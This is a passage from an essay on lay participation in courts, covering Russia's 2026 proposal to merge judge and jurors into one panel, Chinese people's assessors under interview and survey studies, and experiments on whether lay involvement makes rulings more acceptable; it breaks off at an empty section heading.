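Since the 1990s, juries have spread to district courts, where they have six members, while regional juries have shrunk from twelve members to eight. But their use is falling. Juries gave 832 verdicts in 2024 and heard just over 640 cases in 2025. Kozlov said that a court must summon 15,000 to 60,000 people to gather 20 candidates. Merkacheva blamed long trials, lack of encouragement to attend, and pressure on jurors from prosecutors and judges. Jurors at regional courts receive 700 roubles a day.

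In March 2026 it emerged that Putin had told the government and the Supreme Court to work out improvements, including fewer grounds for quashing acquittals. On September 23 the Supreme Court presented a plan that went much further, under which a judge and four jurors would form a single panel. Kommersant's *Лед тронулся* (2026) reports that Sergei Zelenin, one of the court's judges, defended the plan by saying that the jury, borrowed from the English-speaking countries, had never taken root in Russia, and that a joint panel would return Russian courts to the continental tradition. He argued that jurors would no longer have to leave the courtroom during procedural arguments, so higher courts would find fewer breaches. He also said the judge could clear up confusion before it spoiled a verdict, and that his authority would reassure jurors that nobody could put unlawful pressure on them. Zelenin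 compared the arrangement to "social partnership".

In 2009 Alexander Bastrykin, the country's chief investigator, had already proposed replacing the jury with a mixed court in which professional judges would hold half the seats. The 2026 plan is milder because the lay members would outnumber the judge four to one. Zelenin promised in September that jurors would still decide the facts independently, but the draft that the court's advisers discussed on October 13 gave the judge a vote equal to each juror's, according to Kommersant's *«Народное правосудие» обрастает деталями* (2026).

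Critics immediately compared the plan to the assessor system. The lawyer Dmitry Kravchenko told Vedomosti, in *Верховный суд инициировал обсуждение реформы присяжных* (2026), that jurors led by a professional judge would become new *kivaly* ("nodders"), as the assessors were called. Another lawyer, Sergei Nasonov, pointed out that the plan keeps the name "trial with the participation of jurors". The 1993 Constitution guarantees a jury in cases the law specifies, and keeping the name lets parliament change the procedure without amending the Constitution.

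Alexander Khaliulin, who teaches at the prosecutors' university, replied that Russia now has "completely different citizens". That may be true, but the reasons Zarovneva's assessors gave for yielding to the judge were not unique to Soviet citizens. Vadim Vinogradov, a law dean, instead cited the rule that the judge would vote last. Soviet law had the same rule, but assessors still pretended to agree. The draft would also let jurors consult the case file in the deliberation room, as assessors could.

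The draft contains some real protections. A higher court could no longer quash an acquittal for a flaw in jury selection that nobody had raised before the verdict, which would remove one of the easiest grounds for reversal. Defendants could also withdraw a request for a jury, provided they did so freely and knowingly. A court would probably struggle to check this, because the judge who offers the deal also records the consent.

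Russia is meanwhile giving up other forms of lay participation. On June 16, 2026, the Supreme Court's plenum sent parliament a bill to abolish the lay members of commercial courts, two of whom could sit beside a judge if a party asked. The explanatory note says there had been no demand for them in more than 20 years. Three months later the same court proposed a mixed panel for criminal cases. In November the Duma postponed the start of jury trials from 2027 to 2030 in the four Ukrainian regions that Russia claims to have annexed (РАПСИ, *Закон о переносе суда присяжных в новых регионах на 2030 год принят*, 2026). Putin signed the law, and 72news.ru's *Путин отложил введение судов присяжных в новых регионах до 2030 года* (2026) attributes the delay to organisational difficulties and concerns about participants' safety.

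### Mixed courts under the name of juries

Other former Soviet states took different paths after 1991. Belarus kept Soviet-style assessors, and senior judges there and in Kazakhstan opposed juries. Latvia abolished its mixed courts in 2009. Georgia adopted an American-style jury system, in which a verdict requires eight votes out of twelve, and held its first jury trial in 2011.

Kazakhstan was the first to call a mixed court a jury. According to Realnoe Vremya's *Верховный суд представил законопроекты о реформе суда присяжных* (2026), Vinogradov cited it as a precedent for Russia, noting that judge and jurors there have decided guilt together since 2007. Ukraine abolished its assessors in 2011 and a year later introduced a "jury" of three lay members who decide both guilt and sentence with two professional judges. Jackson and Kovalev attribute Ukraine's choice partly to a lack of political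 commitment to a separate jury.

Democracies have also moved from juries to mixed courts, so a government that proposes one is not necessarily trying to control its citizens. Denmark made the change, and Norway's parliament asked for it in 2015. Anatoly Kovler, formerly Russia's judge at the European Court of Human Rights, defended the Russian plan by pointing to Italy, Germany and China. But mixed courts differ in how much power they give lay members. A Danish trial court has three judges and six lay members, and can convict only if at least four of the lay members agree. Under a simple majority, the proposed Russian panel could convict on the votes of the judge and two of the four jurors.

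### What one extra vote does

Even if no juror deferred to the judge, the new panel would make acquittals rarer. At present a jury acquits unless a majority votes to convict, so three of six jurors are enough to acquit. On the new panel, an acquittal would need a majority. If the judge voted to convict, as Russian judges almost always do when they decide alone, three of the four jurors would have to vote to acquit.

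Suppose that each lay member independently favours acquittal with the same probability and that the judge always votes to convict.

| Bench | Lay votes needed to acquit | Acquittals if each lay member favours acquittal 30% of the time | If 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six jurors, no judge | 3 of 6 | 25.6% | 65.6% |
| Judge and four jurors | 3 of 4 | 8.4% | 31.3% |
| Judge and two assessors | 2 of 2 | 9.0% | 25.0% |

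If each juror has a 30 per cent chance of voting to acquit, the six jurors acquit about as often as real juries did in 2024. The proposed panel would acquit about a third as often, and slightly less often than the Soviet bench would with equally independent assessors. The gap between the jury and the mixed benches would be smaller in practice, since people who hear the same evidence tend to agree, and unanimous lay members would outvote the judge on either mixed bench. However, the table leaves out deference to the judge, which would lower the acquittal rates of both mixed benches but not the separate jury's.

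Someone could explain the law in the deliberation room, as Zelenin wanted, without having a vote. Until 2011, jurors in Geneva sat with a judge who could answer their legal questions but could not advise them or vote. Such a judge could still sway jurors by his tone, but he could not cast a vote needed to convict.

The Russian experience is good evidence that lay people deliberating in a separate room will disagree with the state far more often than they appear to beside a judge. It also suggests that separation protects a verdict only until it is delivered. Russian officials who could not influence the deliberation worked on the charge, the list of jurors and the appeal instead. Those methods were more visible. A higher court that quashes an acquittal issues a ruling that lawyers can count and criticise, whereas an assessor who gave way in the deliberation room left only a signature. If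 parliament adopts the joint panel and the share of quashed acquittals then falls, that alone will not show that jurors have become freer, because they may be giving way to the judge in disagreements that used to reach the higher courts.

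## What judges and assessors in Chinese courts told researchers

In China, lay assessors continued to deliberate with judges, and from the 2000s researchers could ask both what happened in those deliberations. The system had faded after 1982, when a new constitution dropped the requirement of lay participation, but the national legislature revived it in 2004 with a directive that gave assessors the same rights as a judge and an equal vote.

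Xin He spent a month in 2012 at a district court in Shaanxi province, in western China, for the study *Double Whammy*. He had planned to observe trials and deliberations, but assessors rarely spoke at trials and there were few deliberations to observe, so he relied mainly on interviews. He talked privately with all eleven assessors who came to the court that month, the official who called them in, and eight judges. He then telephoned judges in other provinces to check whether this court was unusual.

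The eleven assessors were not a fair sample of the court's 42, because they included no one who had stopped coming in disgust. But judges and assessors described the same practices, even though these practices were illegal and both groups took part in them. The Chinese assessors claimed almost no influence, unlike the Polish assessors, who had claimed more than the trainees saw them exercise.

### The people the court telephoned

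In 2011 the court heard 775 cases under the ordinary procedure, which requires a bench of at least three, and assessors sat in 713 of them. One judge could try a simple case alone if it ended within three months. A longer case needed a full bench, and the court was short of judges. The court paid an assessor 35 yuan a case to fill a seat, in a city where the average resident earned about 60 yuan a day.

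The directive required courts to choose assessors for each case at random. Instead, an official telephoned people on the roster of 42, 19 of whom were marked as busy, pregnant or sick. The official stopped calling people who had been unavailable a couple of times, and some judges asked for particular assessors. Three people sat in more than 100 cases each that year and seven in fewer than 20. The least active assessor sat in four and the most active in 139 (a footnote in the study gives 130), or about one in five of all the cases with assessors. The official told Xin He that the assessor with the most trials was a woman in her fifties who came early to clean the court's library and office.

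Courts didn't have to order assessors to be obedient, because they could stop calling anyone who annoyed a judge, and assessors who disliked a court's practices made themselves less available. One woman sat less often because she worked only with the two judges who at least explained their decisions to her. Another assessor had noticed that defendants with more serious offences sometimes got lighter sentences but had not told the court president, because "I still want to keep this appointment for a few more years". Soviet assessors, who had regular jobs, had less reason to worry about whether they would be asked again.

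### Signing after the judgment

Assessors at the Shaanxi court had no access to the case file and normally knew nothing about a case until the trial began. In criminal trials the prosecutor often read the charges aloud in a hurry, and nobody gave the assessors a copy. Few assessors asked questions. Xin He cites a Chinese newspaper's report of a survey of 292 criminal cases, in which 98.31 per cent of assessors asked nothing during the hearing and 69.49 per cent did not speak with the judge. Neither percentage can be a share of 292, but 58 and 41 out of 59 give these figures, so the survey may have covered as few as 59 assessors.

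After the trial, the three members were supposed to deliberate and vote. Usually a clerk wrote minutes of a deliberation that had not taken place, giving each assessor a few words, most often "agreed". The assessors signed the minutes, usually without reading them. Sometimes they signed after the judge had announced the judgment and the file had gone for binding, which the staff called "make-up signing". A clerk explained that signing earlier would cause trouble, because senior court officials might still change the decision, usually by oral instruction, and the minutes would then contradict it. A judge in Liaoning, in the north-east, said the court there used to keep a personal seal for each assessor to make signing more convenient.

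The interviews also show that the judge often did not make the final decision. It could go to the head of the division, the court's leaders or its adjudication committee, which could decide cases in the judge's place.

In one case, a township government had ended a wool processor's lease because it had found a tenant who suited its plans better, and the head of the township had spoken to the court president. Two assessors, who did not know this, insisted to the judge that the government had broken the contract. They may have been legally wrong, since the lease was longer than the law allowed and the tenant had not paid rent for months. But the judge said one reason not to deliberate with assessors was that they failed to understand "the complicated political factors."

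Some courts skipped deliberation because it meant paying assessors enough to make a second journey worthwhile. Courts in Jiangsu, Guangdong, Sichuan and Hainan had bigger budgets and sometimes held formal deliberations. Hainan paid 120 yuan a case. But the richer courts had their own ways of keeping control. One court in Hainan seated a single assessor with two judges so that the judges could not be outvoted. In a Sichuan court, if the first assessor disagreed with the judge, the judge gave an opinion before the second assessor could speak.

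### When an assessor's opinion counted

A retired man who lived next door to the Shaanxi courthouse had sat in more than 250 cases in five years. Nobody had ever invited him to a deliberation, but he remembered two cases in which a judge took his advice. In one, a defendant disputed how much had been stolen, and the judge accepted the assessor's common-sense analysis.

The second concerned a taxi driver who had hit a beggar and fled, then turned herself in and paid the medical bills. The beggar died. The driver's husband filed for divorce during the proceedings, and her parents brought her crying one-year-old to the hearing. The assessor proposed a suspended sentence, pointing out that if she went to prison, the parents might leave the baby at the court. The judge agreed and sent him to speak to the prosecutor, who accepted the idea.

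Xin He thinks the judge was using the assessor, because a prison sentence would have made trouble for the court and it was hard for a judge to change what the prosecutor had proposed. That may well have been the judge's motive, but the assessor still affected the sentence, since the suggestion was his. Two cases in 250 is far below the 40 per cent that the Polish trainees recorded, though the assessor was recalling five years of cases and the trainees wrote their reports at the time.

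Assessors were more active in civil and family cases, where the older ones persuaded the parties to settle, sometimes before the hearing began. A former president of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, claimed that more than 80 per cent of cases with assessors ended in a settlement. Assessors did influence these cases, but they mostly helped judges to clear them and did not limit the judges' power.

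Xin He found only three instances in which an assessor openly challenged a judge. In one, a woman had sold a colleague her right to buy a subsidised flat and, after prices tripled, sued to cancel the sale. One assessor, a friend of the defendant, told the judge the claim should fail. The judge suspected she had received a favour and asked why a mere assessor needed to say so much. She and the other assessor complained to the division head, who ordered a real deliberation, and they outvoted the judge.

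Several days later, one assessor signed the minutes without reading them. The judge offered the other assessor a cigarette and told him that "the court leader" disagreed, and he signed too. They learned from the parties that the judgment followed the judge's opinion. In this court, assessors could outvote the judge without changing the judgment. The challenge to the judge was not disinterested, though, because it came from an assessor whose friend stood to gain.

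In a 1991 dispute over transporting coal, the judgment also followed the presiding judge's view rather than the result of the deliberation. In the third case, a retired justice official found that the minutes attributed to him an opinion he had never given. He protested but then signed to spare the young judge embarrassment.

### Four assessors for a difficult litigant

The clearest example of a court using assessors as cover comes from Guangdong, in the south. A court president there told Xin He that she put extra assessors on cases with difficult litigants, because such people accepted a result more readily if laymen had decided it. Families of patients harmed in hospital, for example, often suspected that judges were biased, and an unfavourable ruling could lead to a protest. When a man fell into a coma during treatment, one judge and four assessors set the compensation. In another case,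 a man in his seventies sued his daughter for maintenance, three decades after abandoning her. Four assessors questioned him so sharply about the abandonment that he settled.

The president's account shows that she intended the assessors to make rulings acceptable, but they were not entirely a facade. They had four of the five votes, and by her account they made the decision. Xin He argues that they could decide only the way the court wanted, since the court chose both the cases and the assessors. This is plausible, but the court may not have needed to influence them. Most people would have disliked the father's claim, and a court that could predict this could let the assessors speak freely.

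The court used four or more assessors in fewer than ten of its more than 10,000 cases a year. Yu and Wang (2022), in *Caught between Professionalism and Populism*, analysed 23 million Chinese court decisions from 2014 to 2016 and found that courts tended to use assessors in routine cases without political significance. If the main purpose had been to win acceptance for controversial rulings, courts would more likely have used assessors in politically significant cases. The shortage of judges explains the pattern better.

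The president's only evidence that the assessors pacified litigants was her own impression. They can't have impressed many people in ordinary cases. *Double Whammy* cites a Chinese survey in which 35.8 per cent of the public had never heard of assessors and 7.5 per cent of legal professionals thought the system worked well. In the Shaanxi courtroom, the judge gave little more than the assessors' names, and few litigants without a lawyer knew why the assessors were there.

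### A classification and the Polish exception

Xin He sorts lay participation by whether lay members decide separately or together with judges, and by whether the regime is democratic or authoritarian.

| Regime | Lay members decide separately | Lay members decide with judges |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Important role (juries in common-law countries) | Limited role (Germany, Japan) |
| Authoritarian | Role cut back by other means (Cuba's popular tribunals, Russia's juries) | Marginal role (China, Soviet assessors) |

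On a mixed bench, judges dominate through their legal knowledge and their control of the procedure. In an authoritarian state, the regime also controls the judges and holds them responsible for their decisions, so they cannot risk sharing those decisions with assessors, who are not held responsible. Chinese assessors face both obstacles, the "double whammy" of the title. Cuba's lay tribunals, set up in 1962, show how an authoritarian state could let laymen decide cases by themselves. They heard local cases, while revolutionary tribunals dealt with political ones, and Cuba dropped the lay tribunals after about ten years.

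Socialist Poland also had mixed courts and one-party rule. Assessors there were marginal in most of the deliberations that trainees recorded, but about 40 per cent were real discussions. All these benches worked under the same regime, so the regime cannot explain why some judges asked for the assessors' views and others did not.

China and Poland differ most on whether assessors could protect a judge. Xin He argues that no assessor in China could shield a judge from responsibility, so judges kept control to protect themselves. Polish judges also answered to their superiors, but they could blame the assessors for a lenient verdict. The difference most likely arose because Polish superiors criticised a verdict after the bench had given it, whereas Chinese court leaders could change a decision before anyone announced it. A judge in Shaanxi therefore could not tell them that the assessors had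 settled the matter.

The classification therefore works better as a description of tendencies than as a rule. Asking whether a bench's vote is final within its own court would also help. The Shaanxi court was poor, short of judges and only one of several thousand, so part of its contrast with Poland may not be due to the type of regime.

### The 2018 law

In April 2015 the national legislature authorised fifty courts to test a reform, and on April 27, 2018, it adopted the People's Assessors Law, the first Chinese statute devoted to assessors. Pißler (2020), in *Lay Judges in China under the New People's Assessors Law*, explains that the law details who may serve and how authorities appoint them, so that assessors better reflect the population. One declared aim is to increase public trust in the courts. The main selection method is a random draw from local residents, followed by another draw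 for each case.

Benches have three or seven members. On a bench of three, assessors vote on everything. A bench of seven has three judges and four assessors, and the assessors vote on questions of fact but can only give opinions on questions of law. *China has over 341,000 people's assessors* (2025), from the state newspaper China Daily, understates their role by suggesting that they have no say in final rulings. Their vote on the facts can affect the ruling, since a finding that the defendant did not do it would normally end the case.

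The four assessors outnumber the three judges when voting on the facts, but if the judges agree, the assessors must be unanimous to outvote them. If each assessor independently disagreed with the judges in 25 per cent of cases, all four would do so in 0.4 per cent (0.25⁴), while two assessors facing one judge would both do so in 6.25 per cent. But an assessor with doubts would have at least one ally 58 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75³), compared with 25 per cent on the small bench. The larger bench thus makes it easier for assessors to speak up but harder for them to outvote the judges. Fewer assessors would be enough if the judges disagreed among themselves.

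The division between fact and law only partly benefits lay assessors. On China's large benches they cannot vote on punishment, the question on which assessors in Poland and the Soviet Far East were most active. Pißler adds that the criteria for sending a case to a large bench remain unclear in several respects, and that the head of a court division assigns cases to benches at his discretion. This gives the division head considerable power, because the choice of bench now determines what assessors may vote on. *The People's Assessors in China's Legal System* (Qiu and Yan 2019) describes a further adjustment by the Supreme People's Court in April 2019 to the division of duties between judges and assessors.

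### Random selection, with screening

For *"Democratizing" Courts in an Authoritarian Polity?* (2021), Miao surveyed 98 assessors and interviewed 40 judges in July and August 2017 at three of the courts testing the reform. Two had selected assessors partly at random. In one city, the police filtered 5.7 million residents by age and criminal record, and a computer picked 3,000. The court and the local justice bureau then screened these down to 300. Court officials looked at candidates' work, reputation and disciplinary records, and whether they had ever petitioned against the authorities. Miao calls this "controllable randomness". In her survey, 55 per cent of the assessors were party members, compared with about 6.4 per cent of the population.

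About 60 per cent of the assessors stayed silent throughout the trial and deliberation, and 32 per cent signed minutes without taking part in any discussion. Nearly half thought they had no significant effect on results, and another 20 per cent thought their effect was very limited. When asked why they never spoke, 39.8 per cent said they did not understand the facts, 14.3 per cent said they had no opportunity, and the same share thought speaking would make little difference.

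Judging by these figures, assessors seem to have taken part somewhat more than in Shaanxi, where they usually signed without deliberating. The reform may have helped, but these courts may also have been better to begin with. The Supreme People's Court had chosen them for its pilot, and one was in a well-off industrial district. Miao has no survey of the same courts from before 2015. One assessor told her that he used to sit in 125 cases a year and now sat in fewer than 20, mostly on large benches.

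The pilot courts were also supposed to let assessors read the file before trial, but most did not do this consistently. However, 70.4 per cent of assessors had attended a short meeting before the hearing to go over the disputed issues. Many judges said they could not separate fact from law, so in practice they let assessors vote on guilt and kept sentencing for themselves.

Judges complained that newly selected assessors cancelled on the morning of the trial or played games on their phones during deliberations. One peasant woman left mid-trial to cook lunch for her granddaughter. Some of the new assessors were also less compliant because they had not volunteered and had no stake in being called again. An illiterate shepherd, by contrast, was proud to represent ordinary people and wanted more chances to serve. One judge said that if an assessor repeatedly refused to cooperate, "we will not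 use him again". The same sanction had kept the Shaanxi assessors quiet. Drawing assessors at random for each case should remove it, if courts actually do so.

Miao explains the half-hearted results as a bargain between the central authorities, who wanted the prestige of popular justice, and the local courts, which wanted extra help. From 2013 to 2017 local courts closed 58.6 per cent more cases than in the previous five years, while a separate reform cut the number of judges from 211,990 to 120,138. One judge said her superiors were satisfied with the form of the system and the courts were satisfied with the help it gave them in clearing cases. Overworked judges would have had reason to discourage discussion even if nobody had controlled their verdicts.

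According to Miao, the final law dropped a trial rule that had let people in poor and remote areas serve without finishing secondary school. It also dropped the original requirement of at least two assessors on a mixed bench, so a court can lawfully seat one assessor beside two judges, as the Hainan court had done.

### Official claims and figures to 2026

According to Supreme People's Court figures reported in Jing (2026), *参审1550万件案件！34万人民陪审员扎根烟火、守望正义*, China had 340,000 assessors by June 2026, 61.9 per cent more than before the law. Under the law, they had helped to conclude 15.5 million cases. Benches of seven had decided 45,000 of these, about one in 344.

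Large benches, which have seven members, are becoming less rare. China Justice Observer's *SPC Releases Typical Cases Involving People's Assessors* (2025) reports 14.06 million cases with assessors and 35,000 large benches by the end of 2024. Cao's *China enlists 340,000 people's assessors, top court says* (2026) reports roughly 15 million and over 43,000 a year later. On these rounded figures, large benches heard nearly 1 per cent of the cases with assessors in 2025, up from 0.25 per cent over the earlier years. Cases heard by large benches include the trial of Yu Huaying, who was sentenced to death for abducting and selling 17 children, a conviction that would have been popular without assessors.

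The number of cases with assessors has fallen. Miao reports 3.06 million for 2016, when there were about 220,000 assessors, while official totals imply only about 0.9 million for 2025. If the counts are comparable, the average assessor now hears far fewer cases, and courts depend less on a few regular assessors.

*最高法举行人民陪审员工作情况新闻发布会* (2026), a report of the Supreme People's Court's October 23 press conference, describes the court's current rules. Courts generally cap an assessor's cases at 30 a year, and software gives priority to people who have sat least often. With two assessors on each bench, the Shaanxi court's 713 cases would have needed at least 48 assessors under this cap, more than its entire roster. On seven-member benches, judges give assessors a list of the factual questions before the hearing and again at the deliberation. Officials said that assessors had moved from "simply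 sitting in court" to "deep participation", conceding that many had only sat there before.

To support this claim, the Supreme People's Court published nine model cases in *最高法发布第三批人民陪审员参审典型案例* (2026). In one, a man in Zhejiang province could not sleep because a fish shop below his flat ran its pumps day and night. The four assessors, some of whom had worked in construction, inspected the tanks and went to his home to hear the noise, which was slightly below the legal limit. They argued that the shop was still liable but that closing it would be too harsh. They suggested new parts and vibration dampers. The trial court ordered the shop to reduce the noise and pay about 3,100 yuan, and neither side appealed.

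In a Beijing case, a man had insulted his partner for months before she killed herself. The one assessor, who sat with two judges, read the whole file and argued that an unmarried couple who had lived together counted as a family under the law on abuse. The man was sentenced to three years and two months.

These assessors clearly took an active part in their cases. They read files, visited the scene and used experience that the judges may have lacked. But the court picked the cases to advertise the system, and it does not say whether any judge first favoured a different result, so the assessors may have agreed with the judges from the start and changed no rulings. The official totals also omit how often assessors outvoted judges on the facts, which would be much better evidence of deep participation than the 15.5 million cases they attended.

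## Whether lay participation makes people accept rulings

The court president in Guangdong who gave difficult litigants a bench with four assessors believed that these litigants accepted defeat more readily, but her only evidence was her own impression. A test would compare how litigants react to the same ruling with and without lay members on the bench. For the Soviet Union, it is hard to tell even whether people trusted the courts.

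### What Soviet citizens thought of their courts

Soviet sociologists ran opinion surveys from the 1960s, but ideology officials supervised the surveys and approved the questions, and the party decided who saw the results. Kaasik (2022), in *On the Attitudes of Residents of the Estonian SSR in State Security*, adds that people were used to keeping what they thought apart from what they said. A joke of the time began "Don't think! If you think, then don't talk!" Party files are no more reliable, because they describe compulsory workplace meetings where an agitator introduced a topic and workers expressed approval, some in prepared speeches, and they reduce any criticism to "some shortcomings". If the meetings where assessors reported to their voters followed this pattern, a friendly reception is no evidence that the voters trusted the court.

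Kaasik counts the election of judges and assessors among the "so called elections" of the Soviet state. He thinks many voters saw that Soviet elections were not real but took part to avoid trouble. People may have treated court rulings the same way, obeying them without believing that the court had any right to decide.

Emigrants could speak more freely. After the Second World War, Harvard researchers gave a long questionnaire to almost 3,000 former Soviet citizens in displaced-person camps. In the 1980s the Soviet Interview Project interviewed thousands of recent arrivals in the United States. *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR* (Millar 1984) reports that almost 80 per cent of those approached took part, after the project promised to keep their names apart from their answers. Many were eager to correct what they saw as American misconceptions about Soviet life. Millar, who directed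 the project, called them a "living archive", though a badly flawed one, because they did not represent the Soviet population. A high proportion were Jewish, and all of them had left. None of the volume's eleven chapters is about the courts.

*Soviet Political Culture and "Covert Participation" in Policy Implementation* (DiFranceisco and Gitelman 1983), which also draws on interviews with emigrants, bears on the courts indirectly. It found that Soviet citizens did take part in public life in ways that mattered to them, but mostly outside the institutions meant for participation, or inside them by unofficial means. They tried to influence how officials applied a policy, sometimes illegally, rather than the policy itself. If people dealt with courts in the same way, a family with a son on trial would have looked for someone who knew the judge before putting any hope in two assessors it didn't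 know. The composer Khrennikov did much the same when he got influential friends to write on behalf of his arrested brothers.

People voiced opinions about the courts more openly in the last Soviet years. In November 1989 the chairman of the Soviet Supreme Court, Yevgeny Smolentsev, presented a bill on court procedure to the national legislature. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Juries Urged for Soviet Criminal Trials* (1989), a number of deputies demanded that it include trial by jury, which they thought was the only real guarantee of the new civil rights. In June 1993, a month before Russia adopted its jury law, reformers told an American reporter that people viewed the courts with suspicion and that only public involvement could build trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Russia, Jury Still Out on Trial by Jury* reports the remark without comment, although two members of the public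 had been sitting beside Russian judges for 75 years. The reformers evidently did not count this as public involvement. Because they were campaigning for the jury, they had reason to belittle the assessors, and the general public may not have shared their opinion.

Russians have continued to distrust their courts since the assessors left. Nisnevich (2019), in *Судебная система постсоветской России* ("The Judicial System of Post-Soviet Russia"), found that most people disapproved of the courts because they believed the courts were influenced by other branches of power and by political and economic interests. In a poll by the Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organisation, two thirds of respondents were confident that an ordinary Russian would not get a fair trial. Only 23 per cent thought a jury trial fairer than a trial by a judge, according to The Moscow Times' *Russians Distrustful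 of Judicial System, Poll Says*. Juries clearly do not just agree with the judge, so giving lay people real power had not won over most of the public either. Still, few respondents can have seen a jury at work, and some may have disapproved of juries because they acquit.

### How many scoffers it takes

How much the nickname "nodders" weakens the claim that assessors won acceptance depends on how many people thought the nickname was accurate and how much they minded. Suppose a share *p* of the public considers assessors a sham and the rest take them seriously. If assessors lower acceptance by *c* in the first group and raise it by *b* in the second, the average effect is (1 − *p*)*b* − *pc*, which is positive only when *p* is less than *b*/(*b* + *c*).

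If scoffers resent the pretence as much as others welcome the participation, assessors lower acceptance once more than half the public scoffs. If they resent it twice as much, the threshold falls to a third. Scoffers may instead be indifferent, making *c* zero. Assessors then never lower acceptance, but they persuade fewer people as scoffing spreads. Nobody counted the scoffers, but the nickname was still in use in Rostov when Machura surveyed assessors there, which suggests that it was widespread. People can repeat a joke without resenting anything, though. Psychologists' studies of how people react to being consulted give some idea of the size of *b* and *c*.

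### Being heard

Research on procedural fairness starts from the observation that people care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as what it decides. They accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they think someone listened to them and treated them with respect. *How Civility Matters in Civil Matters* (2021), a survey of 192 civil litigants in Poland, describes a stronger claim, that treatment affects people's view of an institution more than outcomes do. But it also cites studies suggesting that fair outcomes and effective authorities count for more in civil courts and in countries that have recently changed regime.

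Mazepus (2016), in *What makes authorities legitimate in the eyes of citizens?*, tested whether people see a government as more legitimate when it hears those affected by its decisions. The study had 2,493 students in five countries, two of them former Soviet republics, each read one of sixteen versions of a story about a flood and then rate the government's legitimacy on a seven-point scale. In half the versions, a government commission listened to the victims describe their losses and propose forms of help, then wrote a report that guided the government's decision. In the other half, the commission refused to meet them. The versions also varied whether the government distributed help fairly, whether the student's own family received useful help, and whether the family had lost its house or only a weekend car.

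| Country | Students | Gain when victims were heard | Gain when help was fairly distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 379 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| France | 323 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Poland | 437 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Ukraine | 425 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| Russia | 929 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Being heard raised ratings in all five countries, by about half a point in most and a full point in Ukraine. The effect did not differ significantly with how well the student's own family did, so people who lost out also gave the government credit for listening. But a fair distribution of help mattered more than being heard in all five countries. Among Russian students who imagined that they had lost their homes, being heard added 0.97 points if the government distributed help fairly and only 0.09 if it did not, which is not distinguishable from zero. Among those who imagined losing only a weekend car, it added about half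 a point in either case. So consultation did little to reconcile the people with most at stake to an unfair decision, and defendants facing prison are more like the students who imagined losing their homes than those who imagined losing a car.

Mazepus's figures probably overstate the effect of empty consultation. The victims in her story had real influence, because the commission's report guided the decision. The comparison case was also a commission that refused to meet the victims, which insulted them as well as leaving them unconsulted.

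In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work goal. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who could not speak at all. People seem to value being listened to for its own sake, perhaps as a sign of respect.

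Having a say can also make people less satisfied with a result. In an experiment published in 1979 by Robert Folger and colleagues, some participants could voice their opinion before receiving an unfair reward and others could not. Those with a voice became more dissatisfied than those without one if they learned that another participant also thought the result unfair. Soviet citizens who privately suspected that the assessors had no say could similarly learn from the common joking nickname "nodders" that their neighbours suspected it too.

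### Whose voice an assessor is

In all these experiments, the people who speak are those the decision affects. The accused at a Soviet trial could speak whether or not assessors were present, and the assessors added somebody else's voice. Their presence could make him feel heard only if he saw them as his representatives. A lathe operator on trial for brawling might have seen a fellow worker on the bench that way. The manager of the Kiev clothing shop, whom the state accused of embezzlement, would have found that harder.

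The assessors' own situation was closer to that of the experiments. An assessor whom the judge invited to speak, and then persuaded or outvoted, was in roughly the same position as the students who could state an opinion about their goal. He might well have left the court thinking the procedure was fair, and told his workmates so, even if his opinion had changed nothing.

Hearing from other people can also make decisions seem more legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 181 online participants considered proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of 30 dollars an hour. The researchers varied whether participants took part in a spoken interview with an AI system and whether they used a visual display of other people's views. The display showed where others stood on a proposal and let participants listen to recordings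 in which some of them described relevant experiences. All participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate, trusted the process more and thought better of people who disagreed with them, though they were not consistently more willing to engage with those people.

If this carries over to trials, a losing party might accept a ruling more easily after hearing how ordinary people on the bench had seen the case. But Soviet courts deliberated in secret and did not publish dissents, so the public had little chance to hear this. The talks that assessors gave at their workplaces came closer to providing that chance, although the losing party was unlikely to be in the audience.

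### Experts, algorithms and juries

Experiments that vary only who is said to have made a decision come closer to comparing benches with and without lay members. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) reports one such experiment, on decisions about whether Facebook posts should stay up. The researchers used nine posts on which users disagreed sharply, three each of possible incitement to violence, hate speech and misinformation. Each of 93 American users saw four decisions, attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of ordinary users. The researchers chose the post and the outcome at random, and told participants only at the end that the decisions were invented.

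Participants rated each decision on five statements about satisfaction, trust, fairness and whether the body should have the authority to decide. The combined ratings had a 20-point range. The expert panel scored 1.68 points higher than the jury and 1.81 higher than the algorithm, although the researchers had expected the jury to do best because of its democratic character. The jury did no better than the algorithm. It scored slightly below the contractors, but that difference could be due to chance.

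| Who decided | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Some participants liked the idea that several people would balance one another's biases. But 30 per cent worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26 per cent thought the selection was too lax. Professional judges give similar reasons for keeping control over lay members. Pan and colleagues suggest that a jury might include an expert to guide its discussion, which would make it something like a mixed court.

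Participants' agreement with the decision mattered most. Each step up a five-level scale of agreement raised ratings by about 1.9 points, so the most and least agreeable outcomes differed by about 7.4 points, more than four times the gap between experts and jury. Disagreement lowered the ratings of all four bodies by about the same amount, so having a jury deliver an unwelcome decision did not help. The claim that assessors made unwelcome rulings acceptable requires lay participation to reduce the effect of disagreement. With 93 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small reduction.

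This result suggests that assessors could most reliably win acceptance by changing the rulings. Kaasik writes that poorly paid Soviet workers often felt morally justified in taking state property. Polish assessors disliked heavy sentences for small thefts of this kind, and observers saw assessors win milder sentences in many cases. If Soviet assessors sometimes did the same, the public may have accepted those sentences more readily because they were milder, regardless of who had signed them. Assessors who changed nothing could contribute only their presence, which did little to increase acceptance in Pan's experiment.

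### A human signature on a machine's proposal

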